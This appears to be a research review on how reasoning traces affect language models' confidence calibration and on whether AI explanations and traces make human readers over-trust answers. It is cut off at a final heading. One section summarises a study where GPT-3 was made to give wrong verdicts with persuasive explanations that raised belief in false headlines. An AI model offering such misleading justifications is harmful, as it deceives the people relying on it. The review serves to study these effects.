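When models choose how much to write, their confidence is usually lower after longer chains. Zeng and colleagues found this on two sets of science questions. Accuracy was also lower for longer chains, and expected calibration error (ECE) stayed fairly stable up to about 10,000 tokens, so confidence fell roughly in line with accuracy. Beyond that length, ECE rose modestly for the smaller models. DeepSeek R1's confidence fell more sharply, and its ECE stayed lower.

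An unusually long trace can therefore be a useful warning sign. An overseer who takes it as evidence of careful work may be trusting the answers that are most likely to be wrong. But the correlation doesn't show that writing more makes a model less confident or less accurate, because difficult questions can cause long traces, low confidence and wrong answers.

An invented example shows how the correlation between reasoning length and confidence could mislead. Suppose every extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning raises a model's confidence by 5 points. On an easy question, the model starts at 85%, writes 1,000 tokens and ends at 90%. On a hard question, it starts at 40%, writes 6,000 tokens and ends at 70%. The longer chain ends with lower confidence, even though reasoning raised confidence on both questions.

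Asking a model the same question many times and comparing its long and short attempts would control for differences in question difficulty. It wouldn't fully isolate the effect of length, since a model may write more on one attempt because it made a mistake early on. Stopping the same chain of reasoning at different points is a better test.

Guan and colleagues used both approaches on problems with several solutions. The models had to list every timetable that avoided clashes, or every group of numbers that added up to a given total, and then state their confidence in the list. Across problems, longer chains were associated with lower confidence, as in the science tests. The researchers also stopped a model's reasoning after different numbers of rounds of reflection. More rounds led the model to find more of the solutions and lowered its confidence. Differences in difficulty between problems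 can't explain this second result.

A simple prompt also helped models that normally wrote short chains. When the researchers added "Wait, there may be other solutions." after such a model's list, the model found more correct solutions and its overconfidence fell slightly. Adding "Wait," to the trivia traces had a weaker effect, perhaps because the longer prompt specified what to look for and these problems had more solutions to find.

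This study measures overconfidence in an unusual way, by comparing a model's stated confidence with the share of solutions it found. A model that finds nine of ten valid timetables should report 90% confidence by this measure, but almost no confidence if it is judging whether its list is complete. The open models were badly overconfident by either standard. Even with long reasoning, Qwen3-8B found only about 10% of the valid timetables, and the open models' confidence still exceeded the share of solutions they found by an average of more than 56 percentage points.

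## Why can a model's own reasoning raise its confidence in a wrong answer?

A model writes its answer after its reasoning, so once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the words of the answer are easy to predict. The probability the model gives those words then mostly measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and it can be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. It distorts answer-token probability in particular, and need not affect other measures of a model's confidence.

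### How a doubtful answer can get a probability of 0.99

A model could write many different traces for the same question. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, express the total probability of an answer as a sum over all of them:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

Each term is the probability that the model writes a particular trace times the probability that it gives the answer after that trace. Answer-token probability is only the second factor, for the one trace the model happened to write.

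Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Six traces end in A and four in B, and each gives a probability of 0.99 to its own conclusion and 0.01 to the other. If these ten traces are representative, then:

P(A | question) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60

A user who sees one trace has a 60% chance of getting A and a 40% chance of getting B, but the answer-token probability is 0.99 either way. It would also be 0.99 on an easier question where all ten traces end in A. The user therefore can't tell from this probability which question needs checking, but could tell from the share of traces that agree, which is 0.6 for the first question and 1 for the easier one.

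*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed improving accuracy by sampling several traces and taking the most common answer, which approximates the sum above. The share of samples that give that answer can then serve as a measure of confidence, though a rough one with only ten samples. If the model would answer A 60% of the time in the long run, ten samples would include between four and eight As about 90% of the time.

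When a model answers directly, any uncertainty has to appear in the probabilities of the answer words. When it reasons first, much of the uncertainty may be over which reasoning trace it writes, and may be settled before the answer begins.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where a model settles on its answer. They stopped reasoning traces from three open models after each sentence and made the model answer. The probability of the answer usually jumped in one step. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition maths problems, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after only 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. But the researchers kept only traces in which reasoning greatly raised the probability of the correct answer, so traces that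 lead to wrong answers may develop differently.

A model's confidence in its answer depends on the content of its reasoning trace, as well as the extra computation that writing the trace allows. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced traces with others of similar length from different questions, and the probability of the original answer fell on average for every model tested. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the confidence of Google's Gemini Flash 3 after cutting each trace at 90% of its length, because the measure reaches its ceiling once the model has stated its answer.

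### Tests on questions about images

Welch and colleagues tested four open vision-language models (Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL) with and without a prompt to reason. They used four sets of questions: Oxford Pets (identifying the breed of a cat or dog), OK-VQA (questions that need general knowledge as well as the picture), MathVista (visual maths problems) and MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions).

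The main score was the prediction rejection ratio, which is about 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, without and with reasoning.

| Questions | Right answers | Ranking by answer-token probability | Ranking by agreement across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
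| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Reasoning made answer-token probability a worse guide to correctness on all four sets, including the two where reasoning made the model more accurate. The same happened with the other three models, so the score fell in all 16 comparisons. A version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason showed a larger drop on MathVista. It got 80.3% of the questions right, but its answer-token probability scored 0.011, which means it ranked them almost at random, while agreement across samples scored 0.767.

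Calibration also worsened for answer-token probability, whose expected calibration error rose in 13 of the 16 comparisons. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, it rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But the calibration error of agreement fell in all 16 comparisons.

Agreement was a less robust way to rank answers than the researchers' summary suggests. Reasoning improved its ranking score in all 12 comparisons on the other three datasets, but lowered it for all four models on Oxford Pets. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the answer-token probability of a direct answer ranked answers best on that dataset. On tasks like this, where reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, developers may identify doubtful answers better by skipping the reasoning.

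On MathVista, Welch and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer at successive points in the trace and found that it rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Adding the same amount to every probability would leave their ranking unchanged, but probabilities can't exceed 1. If probabilities of 0.60 and 0.85 both rise to about 0.99, small and irrelevant differences can decide which is higher.

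### Is it the length or the conclusion?

Longer traces were associated with lower confidence in these tests, even after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right, so length doesn't seem to cause the inflation. But confidence was higher when a trace named its eventual answer more often, even among wrong answers.

That correlation could arise because models repeat answers they already favour. To test whether the mentions themselves raise confidence, Welch and colleagues replaced every exact mention of the final answer in a trace with a blank marker, then measured the probability of that answer again. For comparison, they blanked out an equal number of random tokens. The table shows how well answer-token probability ranked Qwen3-VL-8B's answers in each case.

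| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer blanked out | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens blanked out | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, removing the mentions recovered about 94% of the ranking quality lost with reasoning, which is good evidence that the mentions cause much of the problem there. On MathVista, it recovered only about a fifth. The rest of a maths trace can still make the answer easy to predict after the number is removed, as "42 divided by 6 is" does for 7. Blanking out tokens can also damage the calculation, as the fall after random masking suggests, so the MathVista result is harder to interpret.

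In a more extreme test, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer repeatedly in the same conversation, on 200 MathVista questions. After one round, the probability it assigned to its answer was close to 1. They report that the model became more likely to repeat its answer but not more accurate. A developer who asks a model to think again in the same conversation should therefore not treat the higher probability as independent evidence that the answer is right.

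### What may be special to images

Welch and colleagues argue that the problem matters especially for images, because a picture can remain ambiguous while the written reasoning becomes definite. Suppose a model is given a blurred photograph of a ribbon beside a ruler and writes that the ribbon ends at the 3-inch mark. That sentence makes the answer "3 inches" easy to predict, even though the photograph is still blurred.

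This might also explain why agreement became less useful on Oxford Pets. If a model mistakes one breed for another at the start of every trace, all ten traces may agree on the wrong answer. The study did not test this explanation.

The basic effect also occurs with text alone. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Step-by-step reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B more accurate on all three, but it made the model's answer-token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this separation fell from 0.86 to 0.77 on one set of science questions, and by 0.04 to 0.05 on the other two. A small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed similar drops with its reasoning switched on.

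Part of these drops could have a harmless cause. Reasoning corrects some mistakes, perhaps the ones that a low probability would have revealed. The remaining errors would then be harder to detect even if reasoning had not inflated confidence in them.

### Multiple-choice questions with the same answer

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) control for this better in *Multiple Choice Questions*. They gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered both with only a letter and after reasoning in at least three steps. The researchers then separately examined the questions on which a model chose the same option both ways. Accuracy on these questions is identical in the two conditions, so any change in calibration must come from a change in confidence.

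| Model | Calibration error, all questions | Calibration error, same option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

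When reasoning left the answer unchanged, it worsened calibration in all seven models. Across all questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became better calibrated because reasoning corrected enough of their answers to outweigh the extra confidence. All seven models are old, and the effect was smallest in the two OpenAI models and Gemma-2-9B, so the Llama figures are a poor guide to current systems.

Fu and colleagues also found that confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, though two things weaken this comparison. Models were already more confident when they were right, which left less room for an increase, and the averages for wrong answers cover different questions with and without reasoning because some answers changed. Still, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed, so a high probability did less to distinguish them. In subjects such as history and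 moral disputes, reasoning hardly improved accuracy but made models considerably more confident in their wrong answers.

Two of the study's examples complicate the explanation. In one, a model had to say which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its trace wrongly described all four as symptoms, but the model then chose the correct option, with about 10 points more confidence than when it answered directly. The trace had not argued for that option, so implicit answer conditioning doesn't obviously account for the rise. In the other, the model followed a coherent but mistaken argument to a wrong answer and gave it a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. This small gap may still help distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

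### When every sample is wrong

Agreement across samples avoids the distortion from any single reasoning trace, but it measures how consistently a model reaches an answer, not whether the answer is correct. If a false belief in the model leads ten out of ten traces to the same wrong answer, agreement is still 100%.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. They tested short factual answers, not long reasoning, and measured how much the sampled answers differed in meaning. This measure separated other errors from right answers well (AUC 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions), but for repeated errors it was about as good as guessing or worse (AUC 0.36 to 0.54). That is largely true by definition, since the samples agree on repeated errors. It is more worrying that repeated errors stayed about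 as common or became slightly more common in larger models, even though inconsistent errors became less common.

Asking a different model may help. Llama-3.1-70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen kept giving the same wrong answer.

Sampling many long traces takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also looked for uncertainty in the words of a single trace. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that probabilities combined over the whole trace were better calibrated than those of the answer alone for every combination of model and maths test, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. This fits the idea that the uncertainty lies in the reasoning. But *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) tested a popular score based on the least confident stretch of a trace, using 16 traces for each of 500 maths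 problems, and found that it did not help predict correctness after accounting for length. That study used one small model and combined the probabilities differently from the first, so averaging over the whole trace may still be useful.

### Do words of doubt match measured uncertainty?

Readers usually can't see token probabilities, but they may notice phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "wait". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording matches a model's internal confidence. The researchers used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score how decisive each step of a reasoning trace sounded, then compared those scores with three measures of confidence. The first used the probabilities of the words in each step, and the second combined word probabilities with the model's internal activations. For the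 third, the researchers restarted the trace from the same point ten times and checked how often the model wrote a consistent step.

Across steps, decisive wording correlated only loosely with confidence, at 0.45 when confidence was measured from word probabilities, 0.21 from activations and 0.16 from restarts. The three measures often disagreed, so a mismatch between the wording and one of them doesn't prove that the wording is misleading.

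Training on reasoning traces can make a model sound more doubtful without making it less confident by these measures. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on traces from DeepSeek R1. On graduate-level questions, the trained version's wording was less decisive (0.46, down from 0.80), but both available measures of its confidence were about 0.05 higher. The result was less clear for Qwen2.5-7B, because its decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 but the confidence measure based on word probabilities also fell, from 0.91 to 0.82. Both models may partly be imitating the traces' hesitant style.

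Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" remained common in gpt-oss-20b's traces after the answer had stabilised, which is another reason not to take expressions of doubt literally. When the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers in this later text, the model still gave the same answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed a fifth of the numbers in the earlier text and removed the later text. The later text still had some effect, since changing half its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs.

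Even so, doubt in a trace can help identify wrong answers. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (*SELFDOUBT*, 2026) searched the traces or reasoning summaries of seven models for hedging words. About a quarter contained none, and 96% of the answers that followed were right, compared with roughly 80% of all answers. How useful this signal is depends on the model. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries had no hedging, and 98% of those answers were right, but Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven such summaries, and four of those answers were right. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) likewise found that words such as "might" and "could" were more common in wrong reasoning.

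These findings are compatible because a model may write "wait" when it is no longer likely to change its answer, yet still write more such words on questions that are hard for it. The total amount of doubt in a trace can then be a useful warning even if a particular expression of doubt is not. Final answers seem to give less warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56).

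### Is the model persuading itself?

Fu and colleagues compare their result to the finding that people become more confident in an answer after explaining it. People can also persuade themselves of a position they did not choose. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions that assigned speakers to a side at random. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards their side, and they became more confident in it. The effect persisted after they had heard an hour of arguments from both sides, and when the reward for accurate beliefs was ten times larger.

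For both debaters and models, producing an argument can raise a measure of confidence without any new evidence from outside. Chance determined each debater's side, so the added confidence could not have come from that side being right. A model's answer-token probability can also rise about as much for a wrong conclusion as for a right one.

But answer-token probability measures how predictable the next word is, which is different from belief in the ordinary sense. A lawyer who has written ten pages arguing that a client is innocent can predict the last word of "my client is therefore innocent" almost perfectly while privately thinking the client is guilty. A debater's report of greater confidence is evidence of more than which word comes next. If models had generally persuaded themselves by reasoning, the probability of "yes" should have risen when Welch and colleagues asked them whether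 their answers were correct, but it did not rise systematically.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) provides closer evidence for self-persuasion. Models that received advice after answering tended to keep their first answer and remain confident in it. The bias seemed to depend on the answer being their own, so the presence of an earlier answer in the text doesn't fully explain it.

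Unlike a debater, who remembers earlier speeches, a model can also answer the question again in a new conversation without seeing its earlier reasoning. This makes it possible to measure how often independent attempts agree.

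## Do explanations of AI answers, and longer ones, raise trust beyond what is warranted?

Explanations usually make people more likely to accept an AI system's answers, including wrong ones, and longer explanations make people more confident. People often gain this trust without clearly getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The extra trust can still improve decisions if the system is right often enough. Most of the explanations in these experiments are post-hoc.

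### Early experiments

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people who are about as accurate as the AI system advising them. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% with an explanation as well. Explanations added no significant benefit on any task. When the AI was wrong, they made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions but more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot.

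In Si, Goyal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked tricky factual claims with explanations from GPT-3.5, which was right 78% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. Reading Wikipedia passages helped about as much but took more than twice as long. When the explanation was wrong, though, accuracy was only 35%, compared with 49% for people without help. Each group had just 16 people. No group saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone may have caused much of the effect.

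### What models know and what readers infer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and their confidence was the probability they assigned to the token for their answer. GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions, and its confidence was the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false.

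The model then explained its answer. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with these ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows how accurate their estimates and the model's confidence were. It also includes a later test in which the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
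|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at placing more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The models' own confidence was a much better indicator of which answers were right, but the explanations did not convey it. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

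On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also overconfident, but the choice of questions may explain part of this, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those that participants saw, and GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of all the MMLU questions but 55% of the selected ones. A reader with an accurate idea of a model's usual performance would therefore have looked overconfident in this experiment. This doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends on the order of the readers' estimates, not on how high they were.

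### Longer explanations

The second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and each level came in a long version, a short version and a version with only the answer and the statement of confidence. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for the short ones, and 9 for the version with no explanation.

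Longer explanations made readers more confident. The evidence for a difference in confidence between long and short explanations was strong (a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none), and it was stronger still between short explanations and bare statements. But readers did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the added confidence was unwarranted. Their average AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

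Length itself may not have been the cause, because the long explanations also contained more reasons and details. The models wrote each version separately, and the content could change a lot. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a physics question about colliding carts, but when told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it ended by recommending a different, wrong option.

Testing the effect of length alone would require adding words without adding reasons. Steyvers and colleagues cite a study outside AI that comes closer to this, in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even though the extra text contained no new information. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins also found that people prefer longer explanations. Length probably has some effect of its own, but it is unknown how much of the rise in confidence it caused here.

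### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Statements of confidence had a large effect on trust. For all three models, readers trusted answers least when the explanation began with "I am not sure" and most when it began with "I am sure". This suggests that explanations would be more useful if they expressed doubt only when the model's confidence was low.

Steyvers and colleagues tested this by simulation, keeping only the ratings in which the explanation's wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when confidence was at most 65% and "sure" explanations when it was above 75%. As the table shows, readers' calibration and discrimination improved for every model.

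The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on these same ratings, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. But for GPT-3.5, the average across all the thresholds they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations, with a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649. In another experiment, with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure. The gains were similar even though the reasons stayed largely the same, so the wording itself probably helped.

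Matched wording did not make readers' own answers more accurate. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants gave their own, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to correct it. Readers who could look up the doubtful answers might benefit more.

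### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer factual and maths questions in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Thinking aloud, participants mentioned explanations, sources and contradictions as reasons to rely on an answer or doubt it.

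They tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step. They changed only three of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The sample is small, but it suggests that further conversation can make people more confident in an answer without changing it.

The main experiment followed in August 2024, with 308 American adults. Each answered eight two-option factual questions using replies from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Replies included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. GPT-4o wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to defend.

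The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, give d' (how well participants told right answers from wrong ones) and c (lower when they accepted answers more readily).

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
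| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d' means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible.

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers from an AI. The increase was larger for right answers, but they did not report that difference as significant. Explanations also raised people's confidence in their final answers by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when the AI was right and by 0.55 points when it was wrong.

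Sources were more useful, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. But adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, close to the rate for answers with neither.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, versus 24% for those who did not, though people who open sources may be more careful in general. Sources also raised confidence after wrong answers, from 4.92 to 5.43. Some participants wrote that links alone made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so fake or irrelevant ones could lower accuracy.

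Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

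### Explanations for false claims

A model can also give reasons for calling a true statement false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 1,192 Americans rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. Half the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. Unlike the study by Si and colleagues, this one can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the verdict.

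Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Most of the harm came from the labels, but the explanations made it considerably worse.

Explanations for wrong verdicts also changed beliefs more than explanations for correct ones. The two sets did not differ significantly in word count or reading level, so length and readability probably don't account for this. But correct feedback often confirms what people already believe, which leaves less room for change, so the result doesn't show that false explanations are more convincing than true ones when the room for change is equal.

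People believed false headlines less when the reasons given for them did not logically support them. When the AI labelled a true headline false, the logic of its reasons made no significant difference. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were no better protected, and explanations made them slightly more likely to believe false headlines.

### Do people question answers in real conversations?

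People in experiments may check answers more than usual because judging them is the task, or less because nothing important depends on the result. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined people's conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity up to October 2025. A language model classified users' replies to 368,644 AI messages that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of cases, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

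This doesn't mean that users believed 71% of answers without checking, since some may have looked up the answer elsewhere, and the data leave out people who read an answer and never replied. Biswas and Lin also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so we can't tell whether users questioned the wrong ones. Asking "Are you sure?" is also a weak check, because the same system answers.

Users questioned the AI much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned the AI more than 70% of the time. The average rate was 28.7%, so in many other conversations users questioned little or nothing.

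Biswas and Lin found that users were slightly more likely to ask for support after answers that expressed uncertainty. Relative to accepting the answer, users were 10% more likely to check it and 4% more likely to dispute it. Steyvers and colleagues found that such wording had a much stronger effect on stated confidence, but their explanations began with an explicit statement such as "I am not sure", while Biswas and Lin counted any hedging phrase. The hedged answers in Biswas and Lin's data may also have concerned different questions than the unhedged ones.

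The answers often referred to evidence that users could not inspect. About 32% mentioned research, experts, reports or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because a check of about 20 examples suggested that a third of the detected mentions were false positives, and the saved conversations may omit sources that users saw on screen. The gap is still a concern, given that some of Kim and colleagues' participants trusted answers more just because links were present.

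### What if the AI is usually right?

As noted earlier, accepting more answers from an accurate system can improve decisions even if users get no better at spotting errors. Whether an explanation has this benefit depends on how often the system is right and how much the explanation changes acceptance. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, ΔH the rise in acceptance of right answers, and ΔF the rise in the false acceptance rate. Then:

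change in correct decisions = *a* × ΔH − (1 − *a*) × ΔF

The change is positive when:

*a* > ΔF / (ΔH + ΔF)

If acceptance rises equally for right and wrong answers, explanations help whenever the system is right more than half the time. The results from Kim and colleagues give different thresholds depending on what else the user sees:

| Choice | ΔH, in points | ΔF, in points | Explanation helps if the AI is right more than |
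|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation instead of a bare answer | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% of the time |
| Explanation added to sources | 6.5 | 8.7 | 57% of the time |
| Explanation instead of sources | 4.8 | 14.6 | 75% of the time |

These thresholds are rough, since they come from 12 unusually tricky questions and assume that people would accept answers at the same rates however accurate the AI was. But they support the objection, because an explanation would lead to more correct decisions than a bare answer even with a fairly poor system.

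With a very accurate system, though, accepting every answer may work better still. If Theta had been right 90% of the time, people with explanations would have made correct decisions about 72% of the time at the rates above, compared with 90% for someone who always agreed. In the study by Si and colleagues, always agreeing with GPT-3.5 would have given 78% accuracy, compared with the 74% that people achieved with its explanations. Bansal and colleagues observed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the two together.

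In Irons, Cooper and colleagues' *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged facts and summaries that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. The system was right 70% of the time. One group could read the full article, another saw three relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model.

| Group | Answers accepted | Correct judgments | Average time, in seconds |
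|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes. Based on the averages, people with explanations accepted about 98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while people with the full article accepted about 91% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones. People with explanations were almost as good at telling right answers from wrong ones (d' of about 1.8, compared with 2.0), but much more willing to accept answers of either kind. Their confidence in their judgments was about the same as in the other groups, so asking only about confidence would not have revealed this difference.

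Some of this trust was reasonable, given what participants knew. The researchers told them that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, the researchers had told the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. The study also had no group that saw only the answers, so it only compares explanations with source material.

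By the same calculation, explanations would lead to more correct judgments than the full article if the system were right more than about 82% of the time. They would also save time. But this result is an average, and the effect of explanations varied by task. They made little difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as where a study took place, and reduced it most on lists and summaries, which people already found harder to judge.

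The threshold also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be for a drug dose. With the acceptance rates from this experiment, explanations would be better than the full article only if the system were right at least about 98% of the time.

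## Does seeing a reasoning trace help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Seeing a trace may help somewhat, but the evidence is mixed. In a small experiment on hard science problems, people who read full traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. In one larger experiment, full traces made people perform worse. In another, shortened reasoning made people agree with an AI system more, even when they had information it lacked.

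### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this most directly in a May 2026 study. They gave five groups of about 25 people eight problems each in physics, chemistry and maths, at the level of India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. Half of the AI system's answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every accurate judgment. Most could not solve the problems themselves.

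One group saw only the question and the answer. The others also saw DeepSeek R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47% |
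| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 42% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 44% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 41% |

The last three columns are calculated from the two acceptance rates. A higher d' means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they accepted answers more readily.

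### Did the traces persuade or inform?

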